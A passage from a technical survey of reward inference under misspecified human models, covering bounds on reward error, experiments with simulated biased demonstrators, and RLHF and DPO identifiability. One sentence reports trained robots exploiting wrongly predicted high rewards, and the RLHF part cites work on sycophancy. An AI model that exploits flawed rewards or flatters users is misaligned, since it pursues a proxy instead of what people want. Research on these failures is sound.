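The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the human model by comparing the demonstrator's policy with the one the model predicts. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the demonstrator often does things the model gives low probability. If someone chooses chocolate 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is about 0.02. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖².

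### A bias built to mislead

The negative theorem uses a demonstrator who departs from the model's predictions only at the actions that appear in the data. The divergence between the demonstrator and the model is therefore small, but the error in the inferred reward can be arbitrarily large.

A single choice from a continuous range shows how this can happen. Suppose a person sets a dial, and the model assumes that the setting is normally distributed around their preferred value θ, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer sees one setting, 10, and infers θ = 10. But suppose people who prefer 0 follow the model except within an interval a millionth of a unit wide around 10, where their probability density is 0.8. Someone who prefers 10 has a density of only 0.4 there, so 0 explains the setting better. The squared error is 100, while the divergence is about 0.00004, and a narrower interval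 would make the divergence even smaller.

The example is contrived, because a person with this quirk would set the dial near 10 less than once in a million tries, so it would very rarely mislead an observer. Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial. Human biases can be systematic, but there is no reason to expect them to affect exactly the actions that an observer happens to record.

### The bound

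The positive theorem assumes that the model is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c > 0. The expected error then satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the demonstrator's actions. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns the θ̂ that maximises L. Strong log-concavity then implies that L(θ̂) − L(θ\*) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². This difference is also at most D, because no model can predict the demonstrator's actions better on average than their own policy, whose average log-probability exceeds L(θ\*) by exactly D. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

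For small biases, halving the gap between real and predicted probabilities cuts D to roughly a quarter, which halves the bound on the distance itself. A finite sample adds a separate error, since even a correct model gives a slightly wrong estimate from a few observations.

The dial satisfies the assumption with c = 1, and the bound holds for it too. Over many settings, the quirk changes the average by only 0.000008. The bad result came from choosing an improbable observation first and then building the demonstrator around it.

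### What strong log-concavity requires

Hong and colleagues use a choice between chocolate and vanilla to give the intuition that the more strongly a reward favours chocolate, the more likely the model should be to choose it. Let θ be how much more a person values chocolate than vanilla. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses chocolate with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The logarithms of p and 1 − p are both concave in θ, so any mixture of observed choices has a single best-fitting value of θ, and the fit gets steadily worse on either side of it.

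"Strongly" means that the curvature is never less than a positive constant c. In this example the curvature is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and falls towards zero as the preference becomes extreme, because a person who nearly always picks chocolate reveals little about how much they like it. If θ, the strength of the preference, can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the multiplier 2/c is about 19. If the range is −5 to 5, it is about 300. With no limit on θ, c is zero and there is no guarantee, even in this favourable case. A limit that is too wide can also leave the guarantee too loose to use.

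Planning can break the assumption altogether, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample from navigation. This can happen when the same first step belongs to different plans. For example, suppose a walker is heading for a goal worth 10, and θ is how much they dislike each muddy step. Turning right has an effort penalty of 4 and crosses one muddy step. Turning left leads to a fork between a short cut, with an effort penalty of 2 and three muddy steps, and a dry path with an effort penalty of 8.

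| Dislike of mud, θ | Left, then short cut | Left, then dry path | Right | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 6 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 88% |

The last column is for a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1. People who don't mind mud and people who hate it both turn left, for opposite reasons, so a left turn is likely at both extremes and less likely in between. Suppose the walker doesn't mind mud but turns left 89% of the time because of a slight habit. If θ cannot be negative, values near 0 give at most an 88% chance of a left turn, and the best fit is θ ≈ 6.1. The divergence is 0.0004 and the squared error is about 37. Unlike the error caused by the quirk with the dial, this one remains even with unlimited observations of the first turn.

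The assumption would fail if the observer looked at the fork, where the walker takes the short cut. Whether it holds therefore depends on what the observer records as well as on the person.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Two corollaries apply the bound to particular biases. In one, the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, and in the other they are myopic, with a lower discount factor than the algorithm assumes. In both cases, a small bias only slightly changes the long-run values of actions, and therefore the action probabilities, so the theorem limits the error in the reward.

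Standard bounds show how much "a little" can be. If rewards for states and actions lie between 0 and 1, a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ shifts long-run values by at most

$$\frac{|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$$

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 can produce values that differ by up to about 0.9. When γ is 0.9, a false belief that misplaces 1% of the probability over next states can also shift values by up to about 0.9. When γ is 0.99, the limits rise to about 50 for a discount factor that is off by 0.01 and 99 for the false belief. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for people who plan far ahead. It is often pessimistic, though, because behaviour depends only on differences in value between actions, and those differences may hardly change.

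The two-state world is such a case. Suppose the algorithm knows that only staying in B earns a reward and has to infer its size, θ, which is truly 1. The demonstrator discounts at 0.9, but the algorithm assumes 0.89. The demonstrator's gaps in value are 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, and the model predicts 0.89θ and 1.89θ. The best-fitting θ lies between 1.005 and 1.011, depending on how often the observer sees each state. In the previous section, the same mistake about the same demonstrator led to an assistant that leaves B.

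Hong and colleagues' myopic demonstrator still discounts exponentially. Rewards are harder to infer from hyperbolic discounters. Skalse and Abate found that very different rewards can explain such a demonstrator's behaviour equally well, as in the corridor example. The likelihood is flat between those rewards, so c is zero and the theorem does not cover this case.

### The experiments

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three gridworlds, where the agent has a 30% chance of slipping, and in three layouts of Lunar Lander, a standard simulated spacecraft-landing task. They simulated demonstrators who were myopic or had false beliefs about the dynamics, and varied the severity of each bias. They then inferred the reward with a model that did not match the demonstrator, and compared the error in the reward with the divergence between the assumed model's policy and the demonstrator's.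 The error fell as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour, as the positive theorem predicts. These more natural biases did not cause the damage that an adversarial bias could cause in theory.

They also trained a policy to imitate 10 people and treated it as the human policy, so that the demonstrator's biases would not be designed by anyone. The trend held for this policy too. This is stronger evidence than the simulations provide that ordinary human error is not adversarial, though a policy cloned from 10 people is partly an average, which tends to smooth out individual habits.

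The main limitation is that the reward had only one unknown parameter. The reward formula already specified what the person cares about, so the algorithm had to infer only how much. It could not mistake a wish to arrive somewhere for a wish to be there, or explain a detour by a motive missing from the formula. It also could not return a shaped reward unless the parameter measured the shaping. The experiments show that errors grow gradually when behaviour is informative about a single unknown parameter, but they do not test whether errors stay small when many different motives could explain the same actions, as in the counterexamples behind the pessimistic theorems.

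### Why both sets of theorems can be true

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this work. First, the squared distance between parameters can be small for very different rewards and large for equivalent ones. Second, the theorem assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Third, strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined, and they do not claim that it typically holds.

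The second and third objections concern the same problem. If two rewards produce the same policy, data from that policy fit both perfectly, so L has two peaks of equal height. A strongly concave function has only one peak, so assuming strong log-concavity rules out this ambiguity by requiring that no two allowed rewards produce the same behaviour.

Whether a small error in the discount factor causes a small or large error in the inferred reward depends on this assumption. When the algorithm may choose any reward for every step, it can add potential shaping without changing the predicted behaviour. L is flat in those directions, so c is zero, 2/c is infinite, and the data cannot rule out the badly wrong reward from the previous section. When only the value of staying in B is unknown, there are no flat directions, and the same error in the discount factor changes the answer by about 1%. Skalse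 and Abate's theorem covers the first situation. Hong and colleagues' theorem covers the second, and it also applies when no allowed reward fits exactly, as in this example, a case that Skalse and Abate's definition excludes.

It would be convenient if one could restore the missing curvature by telling the algorithm to prefer small parameters. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a concave likelihood does make the peak unique. But the true parameters pay the penalty too, and the argument above then gives only

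$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2D}{\lambda} + \|\theta^*\|^2$$

The extra term allows an error as large as the true reward, even when the model is perfect. Like Ng and Russell's heuristics, the penalty selects an answer without adding evidence for it.

The separate objection about distance explains a different pessimistic result, the theorem that no continuous model is robust to small changes in behaviour. If someone's preference for chocolate is θ = 0.01, they choose it 50.25% of the time. If a habit lowers this to 49.75%, the algorithm infers θ = −0.01. The squared error is 0.0004, below the bound of about 0.001 that applies when θ lies between −2 and 2. But the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum, because they rank the flavours in opposite orders. Strong log-concavity holds here, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of distance.

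If the learned reward is within d of the true reward at every step, acting on it loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) in total, so a small enough distance guarantees a small absolute loss. It does not guarantee that the loss is small compared with what was at stake, and STARC was designed for that purpose. The squared distance can also be large when nothing is wrong, because it counts a harmless rescaling of the reward as an error. The absolute measure seems reasonable for a person's weak preferences, because little is lost by getting them backwards. It is less reassuring in cases like the choice of pension fund, where a small parameter may stand for something that matters a great deal.

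The optimistic theorem also requires the true reward to be among those the algorithm considers. Suppose the person in the two-state world also enjoys staying in A, half as much as staying in B. An algorithm whose only parameter is the value of staying in B cannot represent this reward, so the bound on the distance to the true parameter is undefined. Considering fewer possible motives improves the curvature but makes it more likely that the true reward is excluded.

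### Weaker assumptions in recent work

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) clarifies the curvature condition for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, under the entropy model with a deadline. It assumes only that the loss curves upwards in every direction at the best-fitting weights. It then proves that the flat directions are the same at all weights and are exactly the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged. If the loss curves upwards in every direction at one set of weights, it therefore does so at all of them, and the condition amounts to identifiability. If the condition fails, the analysis still applies to the part of the reward that behaviour does identify.

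They also avoid making assumptions about the shape of the likelihood. Their method looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores closest to the best policy, counting entropy as part of the reward. This problem is always convex. With unlimited data, it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. When transitions are random and the data finite, however, the likelihood can be non-concave, and it is unclear whether it can be maximised efficiently.

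Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees remain valid when no reward in the class explains the demonstrator. With more demonstrations, the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward in the class rather than the person's own. The squared error in the weights, relative to that best fit, shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, with each direction counted according to how strongly it affects behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that under a wrong behavioural model, the reward the model implies is still well defined but need not be the one the agent has. Bounding the distance between the best fit and the true reward still requires an argument like Hong and colleagues', which needs a good model and enough curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical, and they call for experiments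 to see how the rates carry over to practice.

Observing several environments can also supply the missing curvature. In the analysis by Villin and colleagues, curvature adds up across environments, so a direction that is flat in one, as shaping directions are, may be informative in another. Their guarantee still holds when demonstrators are imperfect, but with an added error that more demonstrations do not remove.

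This result covers only some biases, though it does not assume that a single environment identifies the reward. The proof treats the imperfect demonstrator as someone who acts perfectly on slightly different reward weights. A wrong assumption about reliability fits that description because it only rescales the weights, but a false belief about the dynamics may not. For example, someone who underestimates how slippery wet floors are may take risks on them that they would avoid on surfaces they judge correctly. No single set of weights close to their own would then describe their behaviour on both.

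## Experiments with simulated and learned human biases

A bias such as misjudging wet floors is hard to express in a theorem but easy to simulate. A researcher writes a planner that makes the mistake, gives it a known reward, and checks how well an algorithm recovers that reward from the planner's behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) say they simulated people instead of recruiting them because experimenters can't choose which irrationalities a volunteer has and have no independent record of what the volunteer wants. Asking volunteers what they want doesn't solve the second problem, because interpreting their answers also requires assumptions about their biases.

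### Writing a bias into the planning equation

A rational planner works out the value of each state with the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is what the best action there earns on average, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Chan and colleagues produced biased planners by changing one part of this equation at a time:

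| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| The transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism, or a false sense of how predictable outcomes are |
| The reward | Loss aversion, with large gains and losses compressed |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| The discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

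They ran the planners in 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the bias and its severity watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

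### Why a known bias can help

After 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one severity level at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational demonstrator. Optimism did best, followed by a belief that all possible outcomes are almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results show only that a bias can help.

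A demonstrator's irrationality can help an observer infer rewards because behaviour carries information about a reward only if it changes when the reward changes, and rational behaviour often stays the same. Chan and colleagues show this on a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards. A rational demonstrator walks around the hole to a reward of 4 whether the closer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes for the closer reward if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows about the short horizon can tell the two cases apart.

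The same thing happened in a simulated driving task, where a car merges between two others. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer's log loss was 1.38, barely better than the 1.39 or so from guessing uniformly, because such drivers merged in the same way whatever the weight. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four candidates down to two. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

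Chan and colleagues also tried a standard algorithm that returns a single best reward. For the driver with the seven-step horizon, the cosine similarity between the inferred and true weights was only 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. A car that optimised this reward still achieved 86% of the best possible score, measured from a baseline of driving straight at constant speed. Ambiguity can therefore be harmless, since a badly wrong reward can work well in the situation it was inferred from. The result is somewhat optimistic, however, because the search started from the true weights.

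### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues also gave the same behaviour to an observer that didn't know the demonstrator's bias and always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. This mistake impaired inference far more than any difference between the biases did. The observer could end up with a higher log loss than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

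Their example is again a short-sighted person on the icy grid. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they see only the reward at the bottom and walk to it. The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person would walk to the bottom reward only if it was worth nearly as much as the one at the top, or more, so the observer concludes that it is.

In a simplified calculation that leaves out slipping and discounting, a person makes one choice between a near reward worth 1 and a far reward worth 4. The observer knows only that each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, which leaves 25 possible pairs. With β = 10, the model gives a person with these rewards a probability of about one in ten trillion of choosing the near one. If the person does choose it, the observer's average estimates are 2.8 for the near reward and 1.2 for the far one. An assistant relying on these estimates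 would keep taking the person to the near reward, even though the far one is worth more.

| Observer's model | Log loss after the choice |
|---|---|
| No inference, all 25 possibilities equal | 3.2 |
| Short-sighted, the correct model | 3.1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 32.5 |

Here, even the correct model learns only that the near reward is probably worth something. It learns nothing about the far reward, which had no influence on the choice. Part of a reward can therefore remain unknown even when the bias is known.

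The row for β = 0.1 shows that much of the harm comes from overconfidence. At β = 0 the observer would treat all behaviour as random and keep its initial beliefs, and at β = 0.1 it does only slightly worse. It does much worse only when it assumes the person is fairly reliable. Lowering β makes the observer less sure of its wrong conclusion but doesn't correct it. Skalse and Abate's theorem predicts this failure, since a Boltzmann-based algorithm is guaranteed to find the best actions only if the demonstrator chooses them most often, and a short-sighted person may never choose them.

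A roughly correct model did much better. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong severity still beat the Boltzmann observer. So did one who mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. This is compatible with the theorem that no standard model tolerates any error in the discount factor, because the theorem's counterexamples use potential shaping, which is ruled out when the reward is confined to three states of a random problem. The experiment fits the more optimistic theorem of Hong and colleagues, in which the observer considers a small family of rewards that lead to distinguishable behaviour.

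### Learning the planner from data

Because assuming the wrong bias can do so much harm, one alternative is to learn the bias from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated applications of the Bellman equation. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They trained the network's weights until its policies matched the demonstrator's. To infer an unknown reward, they then held the weights fixed and adjusted the reward until the network produced the observed policy.

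Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that inferring both a demonstrator's planner and its rewards from behaviour requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version, they also assumed that the observer knows the true reward for some tasks and can learn the planner from those. In the other, the observer knows no rewards, but the demonstrator is assumed to be close to optimal. They implemented this near-optimality assumption by first training the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusting the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

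The tests used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. There were 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. One kind of hyperbolic discounter foresaw its own temptations and the other did not. Each method received 8,000 policies. The score was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over the results that Shah and colleagues report for each demonstrator:

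| Observer's method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started as optimal, then trained jointly | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, close to optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

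Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues judged the approach difficult because they found that learning a bias gained much less than was lost by using a neural network as the planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need to combine learning from data with known facts about human bias.

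That verdict depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner in the last row kept its advantage for demonstrators who had a bias but no noise. For those with noise, it did much worse than the learned planners, recovering only 9% from the plain Boltzmann demonstrator. This illustrates the theorem that the optimality model tolerates no error. The noiseless biases did much less harm than the theorem would suggest. Shah and colleagues think this is because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square has revealed where it is, and an assistant can earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying. The same biases would do more harm in a task where the whole ranking of policies mattered.

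Their most telling result came from leaving out the step that made the network optimal at the start. On new maps with an optimal demonstrator, the joint method then predicted 72% of actions correctly, up from 64% with that step. But planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, down from 88%, so anyone choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worse rewards. Without the step, the network had learned a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour, but the reward was useless, which is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann described.

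In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples in which both behaviour and reward were known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, with 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. They conjecture that it does better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then invert it. The loss that Shah and colleagues found in 2019 seems to have been a limitation of their method, at least where enough labelled examples exist.

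The approach also works when the behaviour is not an attempt at the task. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. Robots trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.82 on a scale where 0 means the object stays as far away as it started and 1 means it is at the goal throughout. Robots trained on the true reward averaged 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored no better than 0. Errors that followed a fixed rule, such as always aiming at the mirror image of the goal, did little damage because the network could learn to reverse them. Random errors were harder to overcome because they destroy information.

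The method needs a large set of labelled examples. The robotics tests normally used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score on a version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations fell to 0.02. Where the labelled states did not cover everything a robot might do, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards, which the robot then exploited. People must also behave the same way when the method is used as they did in the training data. A laboratory can provide tasks with known rewards, but nobody has a dataset of people's everyday behaviour labelled with what they truly wanted, and the method can't be trained without such labels.

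### Wrong assumptions about the available options

An observer who understands how people choose may still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

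Such a mistake matters mainly when the person's best option was not open to them. Suppose someone dislikes lava, and the routes across a field cross 0, 5 or 6 squares of it. If they know about the clear route, they take it. The observer may be wrong about which other routes they knew, but will still infer that they dislike lava. Now suppose they know only the other two routes and take the one with 5 squares. An observer who thinks they chose between 0 and 5 will infer that they like lava. With β = 1, someone who gains 1 from each square of lava would choose the 5-square route over the clear one 99.3% of the time, while someone who loses 1 from each square would do so only 0.7% of the time.

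An observer who assumed that all three routes were available would make a smaller error. They would infer a mild liking for lava, about 0.27 per square, because someone who loved lava would have taken the route with six squares of it. With only two routes, the estimate has no upper limit, because the person appears to have chosen the worse one.

Freedman and colleagues measured these errors on four grids with lava and a goal worth 2. They drew the person's real options and the robot's assumed options at random, 24 times for each kind of mistake. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so it can be negative if a mistake happens to help:

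| Robot's mistake | Person had the best option | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | not given |
| Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 | not given |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The matching figures in the top two rows reflect a theorem. If the person would make the same choice from either set, exchanging the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the regret averages zero, so the mistakes are harmless on average, but they could still help or hurt by a fair amount in individual cases.

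The catastrophic errors are in the last row, where the robot can believe that the person picked the worst option of all. Even there the median regret was zero, so the high average comes from a few cases with very large regret among the 24 random ones. Worst-case theorems are about such cases. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't prevent all harm. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered others. This natural misunderstanding about what "goal" means led to a regret of 0.67, a third of the value of the goal.

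### Demonstrations from a different environment

The demonstrator may also act in an environment that works differently from the learner's, such as a car with other brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that matches how often the expert visits each state but doesn't know the expert's transition function. They proved that the mismatch costs the learner at most

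$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d$$

where |R|_max is the largest reward in absolute terms and d is the largest total difference between the two environments' probabilities for the next state. If 1% of the probability moves from one outcome to another, d is 0.02. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is then at most 1.8 out of a possible range of 20. At a discount factor of 0.99 the limit is 198 out of 200, which guarantees almost nothing.

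The bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny error in the transition function can lead to a very wrong reward. The bound covers the learner's behaviour in its own environment, so it can hold even if the inferred reward is wrong. Viano and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state, so two policies that visit the same states equally often earn the same total whatever the reward is.

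Matching the expert too faithfully can cause the loss. In one of their examples, an action leads to a good state worth 1 per step, but in the expert's environment it sometimes fails and leads to a permanent bad state worth −1 per step. Say it fails 10% of the time. In the learner's environment the action never fails, so to match the expert's outcomes the learner must deliberately choose the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces its expected total from 9 to 7.2.

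Viano and colleagues address this by training the learner as one player in a game. With a small fixed probability, an opponent takes control and makes the worst available move, and the learner must still match how often the expert visits each state. In the example, if the opponent intervenes 10% of the time, its moves account for the expert's bad luck. The learner can then always choose the good action, and it loses no reward once the opponent is removed.

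In tests on five kinds of grid, the standard algorithm got steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust version often stayed close to the ideal. The robust version did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because it was designed to withstand disturbances that rarely occurred there. The main comparisons used the best of four opponent strengths, but a practitioner would need a rough idea of the mismatch to choose one. The general bound for the robust method is also looser than the bound for the standard one. The experts in these tests understood their own environment, unlike people with false beliefs about theirs, who are closer to the optimists in Chan and colleagues' study.

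### Richer models of limited thinking

Recent work has tried to explain why people depart from rational behaviour instead of listing how they do. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can attend to only a few objects at a time. The driver picks a simplified picture of the scene, weighing how useful it is against how many objects it contains, and then plans as though nothing else existed. Habits also influence the choice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice.

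They tested whether ordinary IRL could describe a simulated driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice. The algorithm could adjust the driver's noise and discount factor and add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mainly used one of two ice patches, whereas the driver had crossed both about equally often. An algorithm free to set a separate reward for every state and action could have matched the driver's behaviour more closely, as Cao and colleagues' theorem implies, but only by attributing to the driver a complicated preference for ice. A reward can therefore imitate inattention while misrepresenting what the driver wants.

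With the correct model, Banerjee and colleagues could recover the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The simulations used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real road recordings. The algorithm was given the reward and inferred the bias, which reverses the usual problem. Inferring both together remains to be done.

Other models separate different limits on thinking. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) gives the demonstrator separate noise levels for choosing a plan and carrying it out, so a clumsy attempt at a good plan can be distinguished from a bad plan. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ask which puzzles best reveal how far ahead someone plans and how much they remember. Their players, who were also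 simulated, paid to uncover hidden rewards in a branching tree. No single tree was best for every purpose.

These models replace a vague assumption of noise with specific mechanisms that psychologists can test. The experiments mostly show that an algorithm could infer the details of these mechanisms if people worked this way. Whether people do is a separate question, and Banerjee and colleagues name validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

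### Evidence from people

In human studies, nobody knows the participant's true reward, a problem Chan and colleagues raised at the outset. One solution is to assign the reward. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants received instructions that defined the reward for two robot tasks, then compared possible robot behaviours instead of demonstrating them. On the tabletop task, the inferred reward had a median correlation of 0.97 with the assigned one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier studies in which people demonstrated tasks with known rewards. Researchers used these demonstrations to estimate how reliable the people were or what they believed about the environment.

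When experimenters assign the reward, they can measure people's errors, but they may also remove the biases that matter most. Someone told to value a clear table has no reason to put off clearing it, regret clearing it or deceive themselves about it. The same limit applies to games, where the aim is fixed in advance. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) fitted a model of limited planning to the moves people made in unfamiliar games. The fit became much worse without the model's preference for connecting one's own pieces or for blocking the opponent's. This is direct evidence about how people plan, which a better behavioural model needs, but the study doesn't test whether an observer could infer an unknown motive.

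The policy that Hong and colleagues cloned from ten people came closer to natural behaviour, though the reward had only one unknown parameter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a much larger system, which Google researchers trained on 110 million trips from Google Maps. It is, to its authors' knowledge, the largest published real-world use of IRL. The learned reward has 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%, which is strong evidence that IRL can be useful with real people. But trip records do not include what the travellers wanted, so we cannot tell from them whether the system learned that drivers prefer a road or only that they did not know of a better one.

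## Results on preference comparisons and language models

Instead of recording trips or demonstrations, developers of language models mostly show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to many such choices and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The prompt acts as the state and the response as the action. In the simplest case the interaction ends after one response, so the discount factor and the transition function, which caused the worst errors in earlier sections, no longer matter. The two questions remain, because several rewards may fit the same choices, and people may not choose in the way the fitting method assumes.

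### One free constant per prompt

Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and two options. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 4, about 1.39. An observer who knows the choice rate for every pair of responses to a prompt therefore knows every reward gap between them. The observer can learn nothing more from the choices, because adding any number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the gaps unchanged. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, unlimited comparisons thus determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt.

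This constant does not affect the usual training. Developers generally reward the model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting one. Adding c(x) to the reward raises this objective by c(x) for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. One can also see this from the solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give in their survey of preference learning:

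$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, suppose the starting model writes A 30% of the time and B 70%, α is 1, and the reward for A is 1.39 higher than the reward for B. Training multiplies the odds of A by about four, from 3:7 to 12:7, so A rises to 63%. The result is the same whether the rewards are 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100.

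If the starting model were uniform, the penalty would be equivalent to the entropy bonus in the maximal causal entropy model. The constant for each prompt is then the number left free for each state in Cao and colleagues' theorem, and the one-step counterpart of potential shaping.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, depends on this ambiguity. Solving the last equation for the reward gives α log(π\*/π₀) + α log Z(x). DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

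Rescaling the reward does not change how it ranks policies, but with a fixed penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving α. In the example, it would raise A to 87% instead of 63%. As with demonstrations, an observer can infer the scale from comparisons only by knowing how reliably people choose, and unanimous choices provide very little information about it. If all 20 people asked prefer A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and any gap above about 1.8 is plausible. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are this one-sided. A variant called identity preference optimisation aims for a fixed gap instead, which stops the gap from growing without limit but adds no evidence about how strong the preference is.

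### When ambiguity still matters

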